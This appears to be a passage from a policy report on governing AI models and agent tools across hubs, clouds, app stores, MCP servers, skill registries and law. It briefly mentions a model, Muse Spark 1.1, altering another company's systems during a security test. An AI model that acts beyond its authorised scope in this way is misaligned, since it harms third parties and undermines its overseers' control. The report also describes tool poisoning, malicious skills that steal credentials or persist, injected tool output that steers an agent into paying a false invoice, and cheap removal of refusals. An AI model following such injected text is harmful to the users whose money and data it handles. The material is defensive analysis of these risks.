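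People can still share a model through other hubs after one hub removes it. Tse and colleagues list Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope among the places where people look for models. Gorwa and Veale also found Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer system that had no content policy and no known home country. Such a system may have no operator who could remove a file.

Removal still helps when most potential users are casual. Many of the people who tried GPT-4chan probably followed a link under Kilcher's video and needed only one click. Fewer of them would have searched for the file on an obscure network and worked out how to run it. The hub should act quickly, since people can keep copying a harmful model for as long as it stays up. Large hubs could speed up removal by sharing the fingerprints of models they have removed for the most serious reasons.

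### Cloud, chip and payment companies

A cloud company that rents out machines knows less than a host. It can see who pays for the account and how much computing the customer uses, but normally not which model is running or what anyone asks it. It could verify the identity of customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models, and close accounts when it receives evidence of abuse. Inspecting what customers run would reveal more, but would also remove the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to use open weights. Identity checks without inspection are a reasonable compromise, although an attacker who needs the machines for only a few hours may finish before anyone reports a problem.

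Chip suppliers have even less information about how their products are used. They can refuse a sale, but after selling a chip they usually can't tell what it is running, and the buyer may rent it to thousands of other people. They are better placed to limit who can build a large computing centre than to stop a particular misuse.

Payment companies can influence a hub's rules without examining its models. Gorwa and Veale expect model marketplaces to change their rules under the same kinds of pressure as social networks did, including commercial pressure. A hub that sells subscriptions or takes a share of its users' earnings may have to change its rules if its card processor threatens to leave, and Civitai has faced such pressure. This pressure can work faster than a new law, and it may be justified when a hub has ignored repeated reports of abuse. But a payment company tends to look at the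 risk of the whole business, so it may push the hub to ban lawful material as well as abusive material. An uploader who loses a legitimate model this way can complain to the hub, but has no contract with the payment company that forced the change.

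## Controls in app stores, plug-ins and agent tools

The bookshop's help assistant can only look up parcels, so a wrong answer does limited harm. Suppose the shop also sets up an office assistant that reads its email and pays its suppliers. This is an agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. A mistake or an attack can cost the shop money, and the risk depends largely on what the agent's tools are allowed to do.

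Agents get their tools in several ways. A plug-in is an add-on, usually from another company, that connects a product such as ChatGPT to an outside service. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent follows to do a particular job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a shared format that lets applications find and call outside tools. An MCP server is the program that offers those tools.

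Skills and MCP servers carry different risks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server's code runs on machines that someone else administers, while a skill runs on the user's own machine with the user's privileges. A malicious skill can therefore open any file the user can.

### Four sets of rules

An app inside ChatGPT must follow four sets of rules, two of which come from OpenAI. As the model supplier, OpenAI sets usage rules that apply wherever people use its models, and as the store operator, it adds rules for apps. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that apps must suit all audiences and respect other companies' terms when using their content. The application developer writes the instructions and connects the tools, and the user decides which permissions to grant.

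Each party can tighten the rules it receives but shouldn't be able to loosen them. The bookshop can forbid its agent from making payments that OpenAI would allow, but it can't authorise fraud. If the bookshop runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the supplier's only rules are those in the licence, and an app store's rules apply only if the bookshop installs its tools from that store.

### From listing to cut-off

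A store can first verify the developer. xmcp's *How to submit your ChatGPT MCP app*, a guide for MCP server developers, includes domain verification, which confirms that the publisher controls the web address it claims. This makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company, such as a courier, but a publisher with a genuine address can still offer a harmful tool.

The next control is review before listing. According to xmcp, OpenAI's current process requires the developer to upload a package, connect its MCP server, fix any problems that automated checks find and then submit a draft for review. Automated screening can direct human reviewers to the most suspicious cases. *SkillScreen* (2026), for example, describes a detector that scores a skill's written instructions and sends high-scoring skills to a person. Harmful behaviour that exists only in the bundled code needs a separate check.

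The tool should also declare its permissions, such as "read one email folder". A reviewer can compare these permissions with the tool's stated purpose, but something still has to enforce them. Isolation does this by running the tool in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine with limited access to files and the network. A calculator skill in a sandbox can't read the user's passwords, even if its code tries to.

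Some actions need a person's approval each time. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. But if an application asked about every small step, people would probably start approving requests without reading them, so it makes more sense to ask about payments, deletions and messages to strangers. The application should write the approval request itself and show the real payee and amount, because a malicious tool could describe its action misleadingly.

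Logs help to reconstruct what happened. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, points out that a traditional firewall can't determine the purpose of a tool message, and a model's safety filter can't detect what happens after a tool runs. A useful log therefore links the user's request, the model's tool call and the result.

If a tool turns out to be harmful, the store can delist it. Existing copies keep working unless the application can disable them, just as copies of a model keep working after a hub removes it. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes one that made every later agent session run the attacker's code, even when the user no longer used the skill.

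The supplier of a closed model can also cut off an entire application's access to the model. This is the bluntest control because it affects all the application's honest users as well as the abusers.

### Plug-ins and custom GPTs

Researchers began testing store controls soon after ChatGPT got plug-ins in March 2023. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined 268 plug-ins listed in OpenAI's store on 6 June that year, plus a few later ones. They read each plug-in's description and technical specification, then installed and tried the ones that looked risky.

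| What the plug-in could do | Plug-ins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Intercept requests meant for another plug-in | 12 |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take control of the user's machine | 2 |

These counts cover plug-ins capable of the behaviour, not proven attacks. Some of the risk came from careless design or from the service itself. For instance, a plug-in that manages someone's server needs access to it. The researchers also found two listings for a plug-in called Upskillr, with the same code but different developers, and couldn't establish whether the duplicate was malicious.

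OpenAI already required confirmation before a plug-in changed a user's data, and said it would remove plug-ins that changed after approval. Iqbal and colleagues thought these rules insufficient and cited evidence that OpenAI didn't fully enforce them. When they reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users were at risk too. A weakness of store review is that the store's operator decides whose risks to consider.

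OpenAI later replaced plug-ins with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people configure and publish in its GPT Store. According to Liu and colleagues, Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 of them and found that 2,051, about one in 370, violated policy, for example by leaking private data or producing harmful content. Some violations were easy to find. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes a search for "girlfriend" that returned several romantic chatbots, although OpenAI's rules prohibited them.

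A store can also require documents that nobody checks. OpenAI required custom GPTs that used outside services to link to a privacy policy but did not review its contents. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) examined 109 outside domains and could open the privacy policies of 92. One of the broken links was a placeholder the developer had never replaced. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) found that two other stores, Coze and Cici, had no usage guidelines for developers.

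### Tool servers that change after approval

MCP gave developers a common way to offer tools across many products. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid MCP projects from six marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. An abandoned tool is a risk because nobody is likely to fix it when someone finds a flaw.

Another study, cited in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers. It found general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions meant to mislead the model.

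For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers running on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414, finding 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the servers he tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access without sharing a password. That isn't always a fault, since a server that publishes train times may not need to identify its users. More worryingly, the confirmed servers offered 687 tools that could run commands on the machine with no access controls. The sample leaves out servers on private networks, which may be better protected.

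Padilla found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared in the three days between two of his measurements, so a store that reviews a server may be unable to monitor it a few days later.

Servers that remain can change without notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, found that half of the servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or address between versions, and two in five had done so without a change in any identifier. Of the servers that changed, 370 moved to a different host but kept their registry name. Most of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company, but a user would see the same thing if an attacker had taken over the server.

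The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so a user can't use it to check whether the current tool is the one a reviewer approved. An application can make up for this by storing the definition the user accepted and asking for approval again if it changes. This wouldn't detect a server that changes its behaviour but not its description, so the application still has to limit what the tool can reach.

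### Malicious skills and how long they stayed up

Skills appeared in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. By January 2026, two community registries listed more than 98,000. Liu and colleagues searched them in three stages:

1. They scanned all 98,380 skills for suspicious code and instructions, which left 4,287.
2. They ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what each skill did. In this test, 762 did something suspicious.
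3. Two researchers examined the 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The confirmed share is 0.16%, but this is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 skills that the first scan had flagged but the later test had not caught, and judged that 1.9% were attacks. If that sample was typical, the test missed about 80 attacks among the 4,130. The two registries mostly indexed files from GitHub and did no central vetting, so the figure is weak evidence about stores that do.

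More than half of the 157 malicious skills, about 85, came from one publisher who used templates to imitate known brands. Skills had existed only since October, so none of the listings can have been up for much more than three months when the researchers collected them in January. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

A 100% removal rate shows that the registries accepted the evidence, but not how quickly they acted. It would be more useful for a registry to publish, for every malicious listing, the time from upload to first report and the time from report to removal. The first measures how well the registry detects abuse, and the second how well it responds.

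The problem was much larger in the ClawHub registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry's listings. An average across registries can therefore greatly understate the risk to people who use the affected one.

### A tool that asks for too much

Suppose an employee at the bookshop finds a third-party tool that turns emailed invoices into a spreadsheet. The tool only needs to read one folder, but it requests permission to read the whole mailbox, send email and make payments. The table shows who could notice or stop this if the shop's agent ran on a closed model, and what would change with an open-weight model on the shop's own machine.

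| Party | With a closed model | With a local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sees the text sent to the model, including tool descriptions and results. Can block a request or suspend the account. | Sees nothing and can't intervene. |
| Store or registry | Sees the listing and declared permissions. Can reject or delist the tool. | The same, if the shop installs the tool from there. |
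| Application developer | Can refuse permissions, isolate the tool and require approval. Sees calls that pass through its service. | Can build in the same limits, but may see no calls. The shop can remove the limits. |
| Tool supplier | Sees whatever data the agent sends it. Can shut down its own service. | The same. |
| Email provider and bank | See activity on the shop's accounts. Can restrict access, cap payments and cancel keys. | The same. |
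| Bookshop | Sees the permission request and any logs. Can refuse, uninstall the tool or cancel its access. | The same, with full control of the machine and logs. |

Suppose the mailbox holds 50,000 messages, 800 of them in the invoice folder, and the bank account holds £40,000. If the shop accepts the tool's request, it exposes every message and the full balance. If it grants access to the invoice folder alone, it exposes 1.6% of the messages and gives the tool no direct way to spend money.

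The agent can still make payments, and it will read whatever the tool sends back. A malicious tool could return text that persuades the agent to pay a false invoice. The model might recognise the trick, but the shop shouldn't rely on that. If the bank lets the agent spend no more than £1,000 a day without a person's approval, the shop could lose at most £2,000 over a weekend. Requiring approval for every new payee would reduce the risk further. If only five of the agent's 300 daily tool calls are payments, the employee has time to read each request properly.

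None of these limits depends on the model, so the folder restriction, the bank's cap, the approval step and the sandbox all remain when the shop swaps the closed model for an open-weight one. The shop loses the developer's filters, monitoring across accounts and power to suspend abusers. The new model may also be more or less easily misled by a tool's output, so the shop should repeat its tests with harmless copies of such attacks before giving the model access to real accounts.

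The remaining limits protect the shop from a bad tool. A dishonest shop could still harm other people, because it could remove every limit except those that its bank and other outside services enforce.

### OpenAI, Cursor and the power to cut off an application

In August 2026, OpenAI used its power as a supplier against Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. Elon Musk's SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's supply contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end the contract, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November, and would not provide future models in the meantime.

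OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that its forthcoming model, Astra, made it more accountable for how customers used its technology.

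Cursor was also a competitor. Fortune (2026) described the purchase as a way for SpaceX to get a coding agent that could compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex.

The details fit a dispute over trust and business better than an urgent safety problem. OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, which would be strange if it thought Cursor's users were in immediate danger. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) notes that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys. Each developer would then have had a direct account with OpenAI, which could improve its monitoring, but the code and answers would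 still have passed through a SpaceX product.

OpenAI extended access at the November deadline instead of cutting it off, and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for how customers use its models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that almost nothing is known about these protections. It also relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed suggestion that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing.

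OpenAI may have had good reasons to threaten the cut-off and then withdraw the threat. But outsiders can't check whether the new protections solved the original problem, and OpenAI could have used the same clause just as effectively against a rival that had done nothing wrong. A supplier could make this power easier to trust by separating suspension for abuse, which would require evidence and allow an appeal, from the ordinary end of a commercial contract.

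Customers have little protection in the meantime. Europe's rules on switching cloud services help customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier stops serving them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). It is also unclear whether those rules cover access to a model. The bookshop would be wise to keep a second model tested and ready, and to set its tool limits in software that works with both models.

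### Central review or limits on the user's machine

The best evidence for central review is that users can't easily spot a malicious tool. Liu and colleagues found that some of the worst skills were named after harmless tools, such as a calculator, and that the length of a skill's instructions was not meaningfully related to the number of problems in it. A registry can also detect patterns across publishers. By investigating the one publisher who imitated brands, it could remove more than half of the study's confirmed malicious skills and protect everyone who had not yet installed them.

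But review misses many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and flagged 620, of which the researchers confirmed 400 as malicious. The three registries that claimed to have security checks contained 262 of the malicious skills. A listing in a registry with security checks is therefore weak evidence of safety. The checks may still have been useful, but nobody knows how many other skills they had already stopped.

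A tool can also behave well during a short test and change later, and the MCP census shows how often listings change after publication. A registry could review every update, but this would be expensive and delay urgent repairs.

Limits on the user's machine still work when review fails. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 107 tried to get passwords or other credentials and 90 used techniques for sending data out. A sandbox with no credentials and no general internet access should have obstructed many of them. This is an inference from what the skills did, since the study didn't compare users with and without such limits.

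Local limits are weaker when the harm uses a permission the tool needs. An email tool has to read email, so a sandbox that lets it summarise a message for the user also lets it summarise one for a thief. Many attacks also work by instructing the agent rather than by running code. In the same study, 84.2% of the problems were in the skills' written instructions, which can direct an agent to misuse access it already has. Users may also grant whatever permissions a tool requests because they want to finish a job.

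Most deployments should limit new tools by default and use review to decide how far to relax those limits. A new tool could start with access to one folder but not to stored passwords or the internet, regardless of its store listing. A tool from a verified publisher could get more access once its current version has passed review. The starting limits matter most for someone who runs a local open-weight model and installs tools from anywhere, because they have no reviewer to rely on.

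## Assigning legal duties along the chain

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary, but the law makes some of them compulsory for some companies. A company's duties depend on the legal role attached to each thing it does with the model, whether that is training, modifying, publishing or hosting it, building a product on it, or using that product. They also depend on how much computing went into the training, whether an exemption for open models applies, and when each duty starts. The rules differ between countries, so a company that operates in several has to work out its duties in each.

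### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system built with it, such as a chatbot. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system in its work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these definitions in a copy of the Act marked up with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that took effect in July 2026.

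One company can have several roles. If the bookshop builds its help assistant on another company's model and offers it under the shop's name, the shop is both the provider and the deployer of the system. The model's developer is still the provider of the model.

| What a company does | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a general-purpose model or sells access to it | Model provider | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
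| Does the same with one of the most advanced models | Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, and test the model for misuse, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Builds a product on a model and offers it under its own name | System provider | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content, and do more if the use is high-risk |
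| Uses a product in its work | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, support staff's understanding of AI, and do more if the use is high-risk |
| Stores other people's model files | Usually none of these | Follow the rules for online platforms |

High-risk uses include recruitment and credit checks. If the bookshop used its assistant to rank job applicants, much stricter rules would apply from 2 December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a company in this position will need written agreements with its suppliers of models and tools. If the company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give it information, technical access and help. Breaching these supply-chain duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

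Duties for models depend on the size of the training run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes systemic risk, meaning the model is among the most capable and could cause harm across the EU market. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must report within two weeks that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it, but they can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests.

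A company that only hosts someone else's model seems to have few duties under these rules. The guidelines treat the uploader, rather than the hub, as the model's provider. Similar reasoning should apply to a hosted inference service that runs unmodified weights, because "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and the developer has usually done that already. The Act's distributor category covers only those who supply AI systems. The host may therefore have no duty under the model rules to filter requests to an open-weight model, even though it is best placed to do so.

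If the developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway becomes the model's provider.

### What an open-source licence changes

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build on their models. Those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

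The exemption exists because publishing a model's weights, architecture and information on its use already makes the model transparent. This reason is weak for the bookshop, which can download the weights but can't tell from them which safety tests the developer ran.

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs both open weights and a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require extra permission above a certain number of users. It accepts identity checks before a download if they don't discriminate unfairly, and narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate and objective.

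GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review of the largest companies that sell access to the model. Because the review is triggered by a company's size rather than a dangerous use, it looks more like the user thresholds that the Commission rejects, though Z.ai could defend it as a safety term. On this reading, GLM-5.3 would not qualify, while GLM-5.3-Flash would meet the licence condition because it uses the plain MIT licence.

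Any model with systemic risk loses the exemption, even if its licence is fully open. This is sensible, because a developer that can't recall a dangerous model should have to document and test it at least as carefully as one that can. The duty to report incidents is poorly suited to open-weight models, though, because the developer learns about incidents involving private copies only if someone reports them.

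### When a modifier becomes a provider

The bookshop's fine-tuning could in principle make it the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only when a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10^24. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the model uses 40 billion parameters at a time and the shop fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens, the work takes about

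6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations.

That is 0.024% of the threshold, and the shop would need about 4.2 trillion tokens to reach it. Removing the model's refusals might take far less data than the shop needs. Training on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10^16 operations, about one forty-millionth of the threshold.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. In this example, the substitute threshold is 30 times lower than the one based on the original figure, but the shop's fine-tuning still reaches only 0.7% of the substitute.

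A modifier that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new model and must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose computing power as the measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger because removing safeguards takes so little of it.

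The figure appears not to have changed since July 2025. It comes from guidance rather than the Act, so the Commission could revise it without new legislation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The threshold is also only an indication. The Commission could argue that a much smaller change significantly altered a model's systemic risk by removing its safeguards, so staying below the threshold may not protect a company that makes such a change.

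### Rules that still reach a small change

The original developer may have to plan for such changes. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. But the provider can foresee that people will cheaply remove refusals, as they have done with many earlier models. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model has systemic risk should include this in its assessment before release. The example model, at 3 × 10^24 operations, falls below the level at which the Act presumes such risk.

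A new prohibition applies however little computing someone used. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act but not from this ban. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes two ways a provider can break it:

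- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- The system foreseeably makes it, users can reproduce the result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards in the weights and around them, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. When people bypass these safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributed the system, and the regulation specifically mentions open-source releases.

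Someone who spends an hour tuning an image generator to undress people, then offers it as an app, clearly breaks the ban. Whether the original developer is also liable is harder to judge. If ten minutes of fine-tuning defeats the model's safeguards, the modification takes little computing but has a large effect, and it isn't obvious which of these determines whether it is "significant". If only computing counted, many developers of open image models could be liable for what other people did to their models. A developer could also argue that it published weights, whereas the ban concerns systems.

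Ordinary product duties apply too. The bookshop has to tell customers that its assistant is an AI whether or not it fine-tuned the model. For high-risk systems, a modification is "substantial" if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose, regardless of how much computing it used. Data protection and criminal law still apply. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and under it a company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer.

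### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including through fines. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Office also supervises products built by the same company as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The bookshop would therefore answer to a national authority for its assistant, and its model supplier would answer to the AI Office.

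The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. A request is an early step in an investigation, not a finding that the company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

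As Mätzler notes, the Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. The bookshop could try this channel if a supplier refused to provide the documentation it owes.

### American and Chinese rules

In the United States, some of the main duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

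California's law makes no exception for open weights, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. But it counts someone as a frontier developer only if they used that much computing themselves. It therefore doesn't cover a person who strips a model's safeguards with a small fine-tune, and such a person would usually fall below the EU threshold too. The example model is also far too small for the California law to apply to its developer.

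The Trump administration has a voluntary federal safety review for leading models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He also thinks the review isn't really voluntary, since a company that refused to take part might face export controls.

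China's main binding rules on generative AI date from 2023. *Beyond the Binary* notes that they cover both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than dangerous capabilities. They regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so they mainly affect hosts and applications there, not someone abroad who downloads the weights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance rather than law.

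Chinese policy has favoured openness, but that may be changing. On 17 July, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about how fast AI was advancing. The Wire China argues that open weights have suited both the industry and the government so far, but that limits may now be necessary. China would give up a strong position by imposing them. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to Hugging Face figures cited in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

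### Liability for what others upload and generate

Hubs and hosts may also have protection under older laws written for websites. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The AI Act leaves this protection unchanged.

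A model hub fits these laws fairly well, since the uploader provides the file and the hub stores it. It is harder to decide what the hub has to know. A complaint that a model contains illegal images is like a complaint about any other file, but if the complaint is that someone could use the model to make such images, the file itself may be lawful.

A hosted inference service has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230. Its machines produce the answer, so a victim could argue that the host helped create the harmful content and therefore loses that protection. The host could reply that the customer wrote the prompt and another company trained the model. That reply is more convincing from a service that runs whatever weights its customers choose than from one that selects a model, compresses it, adds a system prompt and advertises the result. An application such as the bookshop's has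 an even weaker claim, because it presents the answers as its own.

If a company loses its legal protection when it learns of illegal material, it has a reason to respond to complaints but little reason to look for problems. Lawmakers could keep the protection for storing files and still require large hosts to screen requests for the most dangerous uses. This would fill some of the gap in the AI Act without making a hub liable for everything that two million models might produce.

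### The dispute over restricting open weights

The companies behind the July 2026 industry letter oppose a ban on open weights but accept that the models carry "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports. Hardly anyone openly argues for a complete ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral and calls Anthropic's position ambiguous. Anthropic supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, Anthropic's condition could soon rule out the best ones.

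One argument for openness is that people may come to depend on AI, so it matters who controls it. Astral Codex Ten argues that open weights are the only way for users to own an AI outright, without a company deciding what they may do with it. A company that owns its model can't lose it in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Cursor. The argument for restrictions is that a developer can't correct a mistake after releasing the weights, and the victims of an attack never agreed to that risk.

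The blog nonetheless favours waiting. It predicts that hacking with open models will cause serious damage, but that governments will react before the damage becomes catastrophic. Since open models lag behind closed ones, defenders also get some warning. The argument fits biological attacks less well, because they are so rare that AI might go from slightly useful to extremely dangerous between one attempt and the next. The blog accepts this risk but expects that attacks would become more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking would alarm governments first.

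The weakness in this argument is that a ban after a disaster can stop the next release but can't retrieve the weights already in circulation. Waiting is reasonable for harms that society can absorb and repair, but much harder to defend for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban but wants open and closed models to face the same tests. His best example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the federal review leaves out open-weight models, 1.2 will get less government scrutiny than a closed version would, even though Meta can't withdraw the weights once they are published.

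Tests should measure what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, and set a stricter limit for open weights. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to critics who call equal testing pointless because users can strip an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation, but understates how much easier removal is when someone has the weights.

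Governments would still have to decide what to do when a model fails. MacCarthy would ban it and enforce the ban through hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. His opponents answer that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Both are partly right, because a ban, like controls at hosts, would work much better against very large models than against small ones. A ban also couldn't be enforced against foreign hosts without international agreement, so MacCarthy wants the United States to seek cooperation with China.

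Commercial interests affect both sides. Signatories such as Microsoft and Nvidia profit when businesses adopt open models, while Anthropic loses customers to them. OpenAI signed the letter, but Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an Axios report that OpenAI also joined Anthropic in warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the closed laboratories have both real safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that these laboratories could form a "safety cartel" if governments let them write the rules. These conflicts of interest are good reasons to have someone independent do the testing, but they don't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

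The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust law if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the laboratories want protection from it so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The safe harbour would not cover harm that the models caused.

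The proposal would give American companies an alternative to Chinese models and make outside testing a condition of release. Its main weakness is the release schedule. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals trying to copy the laboratories' best work. The institute concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow. If no model passed when a release was due, the laboratory would either break its promise or press the evaluators to approve one. A workable agreement would therefore have to let the laboratory miss a release without losing its antitrust protection, and prevent it from choosing its own evaluator.

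## Detecting misuse and withdrawing a model

Suppose a customer tells the bookshop that its help assistant gave out someone else's address. The fault could lie in the shop's own software, the courier's tracking tool or the model, and each belongs to a different company. Whoever gets the report can follow the same five steps:

1. Confirm. Reproduce the fault on the exact version the customer used, and look for other cases.
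2. Contain. Stop further harm, even if the cause is still unknown.
3. Correct. Fix the cause and test the fix.
4. Notify. Tell the people affected, the companies that depend on the model and any authority that the law says must know.
5. Learn. Add the case to the tests that every later version has to pass.

Containment comes before correction because finding the cause may take weeks, while the shop can switch off the tracking tool in a minute. The table shows who can take each step and where they have no options left.

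| Step | Closed model | Published weights | Application built by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Developer tests the live version and searches any logs it keeps | Developer tests its own copy, but sees other people's use only through reports | Application developer checks its logs and asks its host whether the model has changed |
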